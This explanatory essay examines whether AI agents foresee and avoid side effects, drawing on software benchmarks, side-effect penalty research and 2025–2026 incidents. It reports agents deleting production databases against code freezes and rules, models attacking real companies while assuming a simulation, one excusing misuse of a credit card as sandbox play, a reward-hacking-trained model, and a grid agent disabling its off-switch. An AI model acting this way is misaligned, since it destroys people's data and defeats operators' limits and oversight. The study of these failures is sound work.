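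The team also trained agents inside the simulator. On Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 software applications, the score went from 32.4 to 31.5 after ordinary simulated training. It rose to 36.1 only when the team gave the simulator instructions for each task, such as to return errors or only part of an answer. The researchers attribute the first result to the simulator having too little information about the systems it was imitating.

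Invented facts were less of a problem. After agents practised searching a fictional web, with made-up products and statistics, their score for collecting individual facts from the real web rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The practice and the test both required searching, opening pages and combining what they contained, whereas pushing a box in Sokoban has much less in common with editing a database.

None of these experiments measured whether training reduced side effects, although the bug-repair tests do check that some existing functions still work.

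## What tests of software work measure and miss

Bug-repair scores are evidence about side effects only if the tests fail when a fix breaks something else. If the tests rarely detect such damage, a model could get better at foreseeing it without scoring higher, or score well despite causing it. Comparing these scores with results from games would then be misleading, even if researchers ran the games carefully.

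### Two sets of hidden tests

In SWE-bench Verified, the agent starts with the description of a problem and the code as it stood before anyone fixed it. It writes a change, and the grading software runs two sets of tests that the agent never saw. Epoch AI describes them as fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, define the two sets by how the developers' own fix affects them. If *S*<sub>0</sub> is the code before that fix and *S*<sub>1</sub> the code after it:

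- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on *S*<sub>0</sub> and pass on *S*<sub>1</sub>. They check that the problem is gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass on both. They check that older behaviour still works.

An agent solves the task if its change passes both sets of tests. Side effects show up mainly in the pass-to-pass tests, which existed before the agent started work. Suppose renaming the `region` column were such a task.

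| Side effect of the rename | Would the older tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| Another page of the same program stops loading, and a test opens that page | Yes |
| Another page stops loading, but no test opens it | No |
| The nightly report, in another repository, fails | No, because the grader runs only this project's tests |
| The ordering program orders the wrong stock at six in the morning | No, because the tests finish long before then |

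The tests catch damage inside the project where a developer thought to test for it. This is useful, but it is limited to dependencies that people already knew about.

Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write tests to check one specific change, so a different solution may fail them even if it works. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that reviewers preparing SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% of a sample of the original SWE-bench tasks for tests of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in the Verified version are still flawed. These errors add noise to the test results, which weakens any correlation with game scores.

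### When people read the changes

In August 2025, METR compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's changes, including four that had passed, and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of the 15 without further changes.

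| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took. The sample was tiny, and the agent was basic. METR's list also had no category for damage elsewhere in the project, which limits what the study can show about side effects. The study shows that a change can pass tests without being acceptable, but a flaw such as missing documentation doesn't break other parts of a system.

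METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger comparison with newer models and better-qualified judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

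Even after this allowance, approval rates were 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. This time, they could choose "breaks other code" as a reason for rejection, and they did so for some passing changes. But they had to judge by reading, because the projects' automatic checks wouldn't run on such old versions of the code, and a reader can overlook that a change alters a function used elsewhere. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback.

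*FrontierCode*, which the company Cognition released in June 2026, uses the maintainer's decision as the score. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the hardest tasks, with 13.4%. This score isn't comparable with METR's figure of about half, because METR's figure covers much smaller changes and counts only those that had already passed the tests.

### Reading the database afterwards

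Office systems allow a more direct check, because a grader can inspect the records after the agent has finished. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 164 database tables and 512 tools, including tools for email, calendars, personnel, customer service and IT support. For each of 1,150 tasks, experts wrote queries that examine the final state. Some queries check that the agent reached the goal, and others look for broken links between records, policy breaches or unwanted changes. Each task has an average of 5.3 of these checks, and the agent must pass all of them.

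Of the 14 models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 37.4% of the tasks. Closed models completed about 35% of tasks that needed four steps and less than 20% of those that needed 16. Malay and colleagues read failed attempts and found a recurring fault they call "cascading state propagation", in which the model doesn't take a further action that a policy requires when a record's status changes. In World of Workflows, hidden rules carried out such consequences automatically. Here the policies are in the prompt and the agent has to carry them out, so these failures can't be due to rules the agent never saw.

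Malay and colleagues gave three weaker models experts' step-by-step plans for tasks in the three hardest areas, and the models' scores rose by 14 to 35 points. Plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 added only 5 to 13 points. With the experts' plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score in customer service rose from 16.7% to 55.7%. Malay and colleagues conclude that planning, not tool use, is the main obstacle. But the experts had carried out every task in the same system, so their plans also include facts they found there that the models would otherwise have had to look up. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from having those facts.

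Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because a policy forbids the request or an account is inactive. The agent should decline and leave every record unchanged. GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting did this most often, in 53.9% of cases, although it completed only 21.9% of tasks overall. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 50%. Thirty tasks are too few for that difference to be meaningful, but about half is a poor rate for the best models when the alternative is an unwanted change to a company's records.

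In Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an independent rerun from July, Claude Fable 5 ranked first, completing 51% of tasks and passing 79% of individual checks. With 5.3 checks per task, it would have completed only about 29% of tasks if errors were independent, so the errors are concentrated in some of the tasks here too. The same result, 51.1%, still led the December leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, which by then included runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. When a score stops rising, the remaining tasks may be hard or some of their checks may be wrong, and the leaderboard can't show which.

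One of the published tasks shows how narrow such checks can be. The agent has to prepare for an audit by creating a shared folder with four documents, marking two incidents as resolved, and deleting an obsolete budget report. Artificial Analysis lists five queries for grading the result, which cover the incidents, the folder, the number of files in it and the auditors' access. An agent that added a fifth file would score zero. None of the queries checks the deletion, so an agent that deleted the wrong report but did everything else correctly would apparently get full marks.

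### A game with several players connected

Some faults appear only when software runs on more than one machine. In an online game, one computer, the *server*, holds the definitive state, and each player's computer, a *client*, keeps its own copy. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) gives a character's health as an example. One test can confirm that the game calculates damage correctly, and another that the character loses health on the server, but neither shows that the other players' screens will change.

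La and colleagues took nine existing projects made with Unreal Engine 5, a widely used program for building games, and removed features from them to create 110 tasks. The agent reads a description of the missing feature and writes C++ code to restore it. Hidden tests then run at three levels. *Unit tests* run single functions, *integration tests* place objects in an artificial world, and full-session tests start the whole game. In 53 tasks, some of the full-session tests also inspect a connected client's copy of the game state.

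To find out what each level catches, La and colleagues planted faults in correct solutions.

| Kind of planted fault | Planted | Caught by some test | Caught, but by no unit or integration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error inside one function | 207 | 97% | 45 |
| Mismatch between files | 91 | 97% | 35 |
| Work done at the wrong moment | 76 | 95% | 28 |
| Server and clients disagree | 67 | 97% | 55 |

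For faults between server and clients, unit and integration tests are almost useless, and 51 of the 55 in the last row came to light only when a test looked at a client. (The 97% is optimistic, since La and colleagues had used these same faults to find and repair weak tests.)

The gap is smaller, but still large, for mistakes the agents actually made. Of 493 submissions that passed all the narrower tests, 209 failed in a full session, partly because some tasks had few narrower tests. On tasks that also had integration tests, 69 of 269 such submissions failed, or about a quarter. Of 348 submissions that passed every test confined to one copy of the game, 64 failed on a client. Without the full-session tests, every model's score would have been 13 to 21 points higher.

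Claude Fable 5 did best with 46.4%, and no model solved 43 of the tasks. Timing, connections between files and disagreement between copies played a part in 615 of the 821 submissions that ran but failed a test. However, 618 of the 821 also failed a test of logic inside one function, so these counts don't show that tangled dependencies are the main cause of failure. Agents had instructions not to run the game, so they couldn't have watched a client go out of sync. Since the hidden tests follow the description of the missing feature, they mostly check intended indirect effects. An agent that restored the health bar but broke the inventory could pass if no test covered the inventory.

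### Tests beyond the single bug fix

Three tests from 2026 require more than a small repair. *DeepSWE*, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories. According to Epoch AI, its designers wrote every task from scratch, so no model can have read the solution, and graded each with hand-written checks of what the program does, regardless of its internal structure. Solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that by mid-2026 GPT-5.5 led with 70%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 58%.

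Weaker models fell much further behind on DeepSWE than they had on older tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*.

In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a working program and its documentation, but not its code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. To check the result, Yang and colleagues had agents generate a wide range of inputs and compared the two programs' outputs. The task resembles learning a game's rules by playing, because the agent can run the original and watch what happens, and it requires close attention to undocumented behaviour. The test is very strict. By mid-2026 no model had reproduced any of the 200 programs perfectly, and Claude Opus 4.7 had passed at least 95% of the tests on only six.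 But the agent chooses its own design, which Yang and colleagues found was usually one large file, and no other software relies on the new program yet, so the test doesn't show whether an agent can avoid breaking someone else's work.

*ITBench-AA* tests diagnosis rather than foresight. For each of 59 incidents, the agent gets saved alerts, error records and a map of the system, and has to work back to the cause. In one, seven alerts reported high error rates because someone had taken servers offline for maintenance. An agent that misses any contributing cause scores zero for the incident. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 46.7% and GPT-5.5 had 45.8%. Tracing a failure back to its cause surely draws on some of the same knowledge as predicting it, but the agent starts with alerts showing that something broke and roughly where, which the developer renaming a column did not have.

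### Predicting what a change will break

A few tests in change impact analysis require a model to predict what a code change will affect. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 and a smaller version of it could identify the other pieces of code a change would affect. Including the exact lines that had changed helped both models only slightly.

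Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, built a test much closer to the nightly report. Their systems consist of several repositories, services and data stores. Each change leaves its own repository consistent, so all the local tests pass by design, and the model has to name the components elsewhere that will break. They call these the change's *blast set*. The score is F1:

F1 = 2 × correct names ÷ (names predicted + components that broke)

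If a change breaks four components and the model names five, three of them correctly, it scores 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67.

On simulated systems, a conventional tool that follows recorded dependencies scored 0.431, and a language model trained on the results of earlier changes scored 0.571. The model's advantage came from unrecorded dependencies, since the tool did better on recorded ones. On real software libraries, the trained model scored only 0.142 for failures through unrecorded dependencies, and 0.198 when it could also see how each program used the changed function. Most of the models in the study were small, with three billion parameters, so the best current models might do much better. Any model would still make some errors, because two systems with identical recorded dependencies can react differently to the same change.

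### Damage that builds up

Tests made of single tasks end before the later consequences of a change appear. Scores fall steeply when tasks follow one another. In *SWE-EVO*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of tasks that required developing a project over several versions. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites a study by Deng and colleagues in which pass rates dropped from 80% to 38% over 98 linked milestones. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on maintaining projects over time and found that they had particular trouble with *regressions*, which are things that used to work and no longer do.

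The newest test of this kind is Zeng and colleagues' Multi-step SWE, from November 2026. It has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, each a substantial job with two to four hours allowed. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it through four later versions of the language. Each step starts from the code the agent left behind, and most steps test the older behaviour again. Where a new version of Lua deliberately changes a result, the tests check for the new result, so the agent has to tell intended changes from accidental ones.

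Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the tasks were never completed by any model. The 18.5% rate doesn't necessarily indicate severe accumulated damage. The tasks average 8.3 steps, so a model that passed each step 82% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about the same share. A step can also fail for other reasons, such as code that is too slow.

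Pan and colleagues isolated the harm that an agent's earlier changes do to its later work. They built 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The task and tests were the same both times, so any difference in results came from the starting code. In one example, an agent's first change included code that split a file into lines incorrectly. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own because it reused the faulty logic.

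Over 1,996 such pairs, agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. When all the earlier tests had to pass too, the difference was 14.0 points. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting versions already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of tasks that began this way ended with every test passing. The failures in the starting versions include first tasks that the agent had never solved as well as working behaviour that it broke, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure side effects alone.

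The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's earlier work passed all its tests and hadn't already solved the next task. Agents did 2.7 points better when building on their own code, though the margin of error includes zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that unrepaired failures cause the harm, and that agent-written code is not in itself harder to build on. This is encouraging, but half of the projects had fewer than 1,750 lines of code, and the typical change was 17 lines. Complex dependencies have little chance to develop over three small changes to a small project.

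### The effects nobody listed

All these tests require someone to decide beforehand what to check, and the most damaging side effects tend to be the ones nobody thought of. A grader can avoid this problem by recording everything that changed. World of Workflows does this with audit logs, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a similar approach for business tasks. Its software extracts an agent's side effects after each run and can detect, for example, that the agent edited the wrong customer's record. Recording every change works here because the test contains the whole system. No such record exists for a change whose effects pass through another team's repository or a supplier's computers.

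Ordinary bug-repair scores measure only a small part of the ability to handle tangled dependencies, because they cover only dependencies within one project that developers had already protected with tests. Newer tests add difficulties such as company policies, several connected machines or a long series of changes. Only Su and colleagues' test makes unrecorded dependencies between separate components the main difficulty, and most of its systems are artificial. If a text-adventure score failed to predict success on SWE-bench Verified, this would be weak evidence against a shared skill of foreseeing side effects.

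## Whether predicting side effects leads to avoiding them

An agent can foresee damage to a live database and cause it anyway, either because the damage doesn't affect its goal or because the agent doesn't treat the system as real. Agents in World of Workflows often broke policies because of rules they couldn't see. But in EnterpriseOps-Gym, the prompt stated the policies, and the best models still failed to decline about half of the impossible tasks.

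### A penalty for closing off options

AI safety researchers studied this problem in grid worlds before language models could operate software. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase in its path, whether or not it can predict that the vase will break. Nobody can list every side effect in advance, so the researchers looked for a general penalty for causing them.

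Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this reward at each step:

task reward − β × *d*

Here *d* measures how far the current state is from a *baseline*, or comparison state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, which takes only a little longer. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the task has a high reward and can't be done any other way.

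*Relative reachability* defines *d* as the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

*d* = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σ<sub>s</sub> max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

In the simplest version, for a world without chance, *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a box blocks the agent's way in a world with ten states, all of which the agent could reach if it did nothing. Pushing the box to the right leaves eight within reach, so *d* is 0.2. Pushing it into a corner leaves three, so *d* is 0.7, but this route is quicker and earns 1 point instead of 0.9. If β is 0.5 and the penalty applies once, pushing the box to the right is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and pushing it into the corner is worth 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

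An older penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the exact baseline state. If neither push allows that, both get the full penalty of 1, and the corner route scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4.

The choice of baseline also matters. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. When the baseline was the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

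Company software would need a similar choice, because orders arrive and records change all day. A penalty for every difference from the starting state would count each new order as damage.

### A penalty for changing what other goals can achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, based their penalty on goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some extra goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

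penalized reward = task reward − λ × Σ<sub>i</sub> |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(action) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(nothing)| ÷ Σ<sub>i</sub> *Q*<sub>i</sub>(nothing)

*Q*<sub>i</sub>(action) is the best total score the agent could still expect on extra goal *i* after taking the action, and *Q*<sub>i</sub>(nothing) is the best total it could still expect after doing nothing for one turn. The weight λ plays the same role as β.

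Suppose the player in the pumping station can open the north door with a key or by cutting the power cable, which nobody can repair. Either way earns 1 point.

| Extra goal | Do nothing | Cut the cable | Use the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend time in a dry cellar | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Spend time in the control room | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Spend time beyond the north door | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total change from doing nothing | | 9 | 2 |

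The scores for doing nothing add up to 20. With λ at 0.6, cutting the cable is worth 1 − 0.6 × 9/20 = 0.73, and using the key is worth 1 − 0.6 × 2/20 = 0.94.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve various goals. An agent that expects someone to switch it off could score higher on many goals by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that.

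The extra goals don't need to mention harm. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five could be enough. Their explanation is that breaking something usually interferes with many goals at once.

The method still depends on prediction. If the player pulls the lever, the cellar stays dry for three turns, and the player could push the lever back up in time. The best available score for the cellar goal therefore barely changes, and the formula doesn't account for the flood. One of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested failed in a similar way, disabling an off-switch whose effect came two turns later. One remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing for several turns after the action, but the agent can only penalize itself for a cascade it is able to predict.

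### SafeLife

The early grid worlds had only dozens of states and one side effect per level. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The player earns points by building or clearing patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby are worth no points, and a careless move can start a change that spreads across them. The software measures side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those in a run where the player did nothing.

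Agents trained only for points became good at the tasks but not at protecting the green cells. Their side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, then levelled off while their performance kept improving. But these agents had no explicit model of the world, so the result doesn't show that they predicted the damage and caused it anyway.

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Strong penalties made agents do almost nothing. On boards where a *spawner* kept producing new cells, the penalty encouraged agents to destroy it, because that kept the board closer to its starting state.

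*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife using a single extra goal. A small neural network trained on random play generated this goal, so nobody had to specify anything about green cells. The table compares the penalized agent with one trained the same way but without a penalty.

| Task | Points | Side effects |
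|---|---|---|
| Build patterns on a static board | higher | 28% as many |
| Build patterns on a static board with more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns on a board with spawners | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Clear patterns on a static board | about equal | about 75% as many |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task and clearly lowered the score in only one. But these tests used the same boards the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to increase when training covered more boards, although they stayed below those of the unpenalized agent. If the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

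These methods are hard to apply to company software because nobody can calculate the best achievable score for even one arbitrary goal across a real business system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents. Weaker models or simple rules score each proposed action and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system penalizes actions whose scores differ greatly from the default's, and it raises the penalty after harm and lowers it after safe actions. On a modified version of SWE-bench, the system restrained a stronger model that had been set up to misbehave.

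### Harm in text games

In TALES and TextQuests, a player that floods the cellar keeps its points. Two earlier tests, Jiminy Cricket (2021) and MACHIAVELLI (2023), recorded harm separately from success. Jiminy Cricket labels actions in the code of 25 text adventures as good or bad, with a degree of seriousness. MACHIAVELLI also labels actions, in 134 stories where the player chooses from a list, and its labels cover deception and power-seeking as well as injury. In both tests, agents trained only for points did considerable harm, which researchers reduced by steering them towards acceptable actions.

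These scores combine side effects with harm that the player chooses as a means to an end. A player who robs a character to get a key, for example, has foreseen the harm. A low harm score may therefore reflect restraint more than foresight, and the prediction tests don't measure restraint.

Overman and Bayati's method also reduced harm in MACHIAVELLI, so the same kind of control can work in both stories and code, but this doesn't show whether the models that behave worst in stories also do the most damage to real software systems such as databases. Testing that would require harm scores for the same models in both settings, corrected for general ability. For story scores to predict real damage, the models would also have to treat a story and a live system alike, and the incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt that they do.

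### Deleted databases

Several well-known accidents involve agents that deleted live data. In some, the agent seems not to have known what its command would affect. In others, it broke a rule that would have prevented the damage even if the agent had not foreseen it.

The clearest example of an agent breaking a rule is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent from the coding company Replit. The test took place during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and later wrote that it had run commands without permission. It could have followed the freeze without predicting what the commands would do.

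*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes a failure to predict a side effect. Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to set up a new website and wanted to remove some duplicate resources. The agent suggested `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything in a setup managed by the tool Terraform. It reasoned that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and let the agent run the command, which deleted the whole live system of an older course site, including its database.

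According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the live site as safe to delete. Neither Grigorev nor the agent noticed. Tom's Hardware adds that Claude had earlier advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure, but that Grigorev decided separate setups weren't worth the trouble. The agent had given sensible general advice, but it didn't check which resources this command would delete.

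The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 involved failures of both prediction and avoidance. The agent had guessed that its command would affect only staging. It also had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked, as Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Deleting a storage volume is plainly destructive, so the rule should have stopped the agent even if it did not know the deletion was irreversible. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* describes a further cause, an access token with much broader permissions than the job needed.

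Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. An agent in this position may correctly predict that a command will erase everything but consider that harmless because it doesn't know which system it is connected to.

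| Incident | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent changed live data during a freeze | Failure to heed |
| Grigorev's course site, reported March 2026 | The command covered more than the duplicates | Failure to foresee |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent guessed what the deletion would affect and broke a rule against destructive commands | Both |
| Developer's database, July 2026 | The agent took the live system for a test copy | Failure to identify the system |

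This classification relies partly on the agents' own explanations. Four accidents also can't show how often each failure occurs, because people rarely publish cases where an agent checked first and stopped.

### Models that treated real systems as simulated

The best evidence on this kind of confusion comes from cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real organizations' systems. Each model had to find a secret on a practice machine. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

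In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The strongest evidence of bias concerns Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took the outputs the model had received during its run and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly recognized only about 1% of them as real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but usually didn't during the task.

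Recognizing that the system might be real also had little effect on what the model did. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic edited the record to add signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the practice environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before.

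An expected-cost calculation shows why a small doubt should have mattered:

expected cost = probability that the system is real × cost of the harm if it is

At one point, Mythos 5 told a questioner that the probability of harming a real company was 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. If harming a real company is a thousand times as bad as completing the exercise is good, even a 1% chance makes the expected harm ten times the benefit. The same calculation applies to an agent about to delete what is probably a staging database.

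### How much the false instruction explains

One reading is that the models did what they were told. The exercise required them to attack something, their instructions ruled out the internet, and nobody had listed which systems were off limits. On this reading, their conduct shows little about how an agent would behave with a database it knew was live.

Several experiments support this. When Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was real, Mythos 5 never continued along its original route, although it looked for a simulated system in 22% of replays. An internal research model always stopped attacking when its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real, and never stopped when the statement described the target as simulated. When given a clear way to quit without penalty, which its original task lacked, that model also gave up the task in every replay within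 four turns of losing its assigned target.

Claude Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it recognized that its target was a real company and continued anyway. It wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and it rarely tried to check. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model interacted with the system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth case never called its surroundings simulated either, though it treated the outside machines as part of the exercise.

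A separate case also suggests that the false instruction doesn't explain everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

The false instruction was therefore an important cause, but the models could have questioned it and mostly didn't. They also followed correct instructions less reliably as a task went on. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A coding agent that reads about a code freeze at the start of a long session could have the same problem, although Anthropic measured this only in the cybersecurity runs.

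### Whether simulated practice teaches carelessness

The other interpretation is that training is to blame. Language models now practise in large numbers of simulated offices, websites and computers, where a deleted record or a stolen password harms nobody. A model might learn that its surroundings are usually fake, that damage doesn't matter, or both. If so, practice in simple worlds could improve an agent's predictions while making it less careful with real systems.

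Anthropic found examples of this reasoning in its training records. In one, Mythos 5 considered whether using a colleague's credit card without clear permission would be wrong, then went ahead because it correctly believed it was in a sandbox. Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. But episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts this way made up only about 0.025% of its training, and they became less common as training continued. If training had steadily rewarded this habit, the rate should have risen.

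The evidence that flawed rewards can teach bad conduct is stronger. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged it to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did.

Simulated practice can also teach restraint. In some training tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more environments designed to teach appropriate limits. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same starting point without the added environments, scored about 4.1.

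Newer models also behave better despite extensive training in simulations. In a recreation of the cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In simulated software engineering and data tasks that were impossible to finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 59% of runs, Opus 5 in about 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in about 0%.

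These recreations share a weakness with game-based tests of harm. In the cybersecurity version, the two newer models did severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Such a test can't show what they would do in a real system that they recognized as real. It is better evidence of what they would do in a real system that they mistook for a fake one, as in the July database deletion.

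All these results come from Anthropic, which made the models, and the incidents occurred in only seven runs. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's training comparison changed which limits the model practised respecting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training in worlds without consequences. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same simulated jobs but penalise only one copy for side effects. Researchers could then give both copies access to a disposable system that looked live, and count how often each checked what a command would affect before running it.
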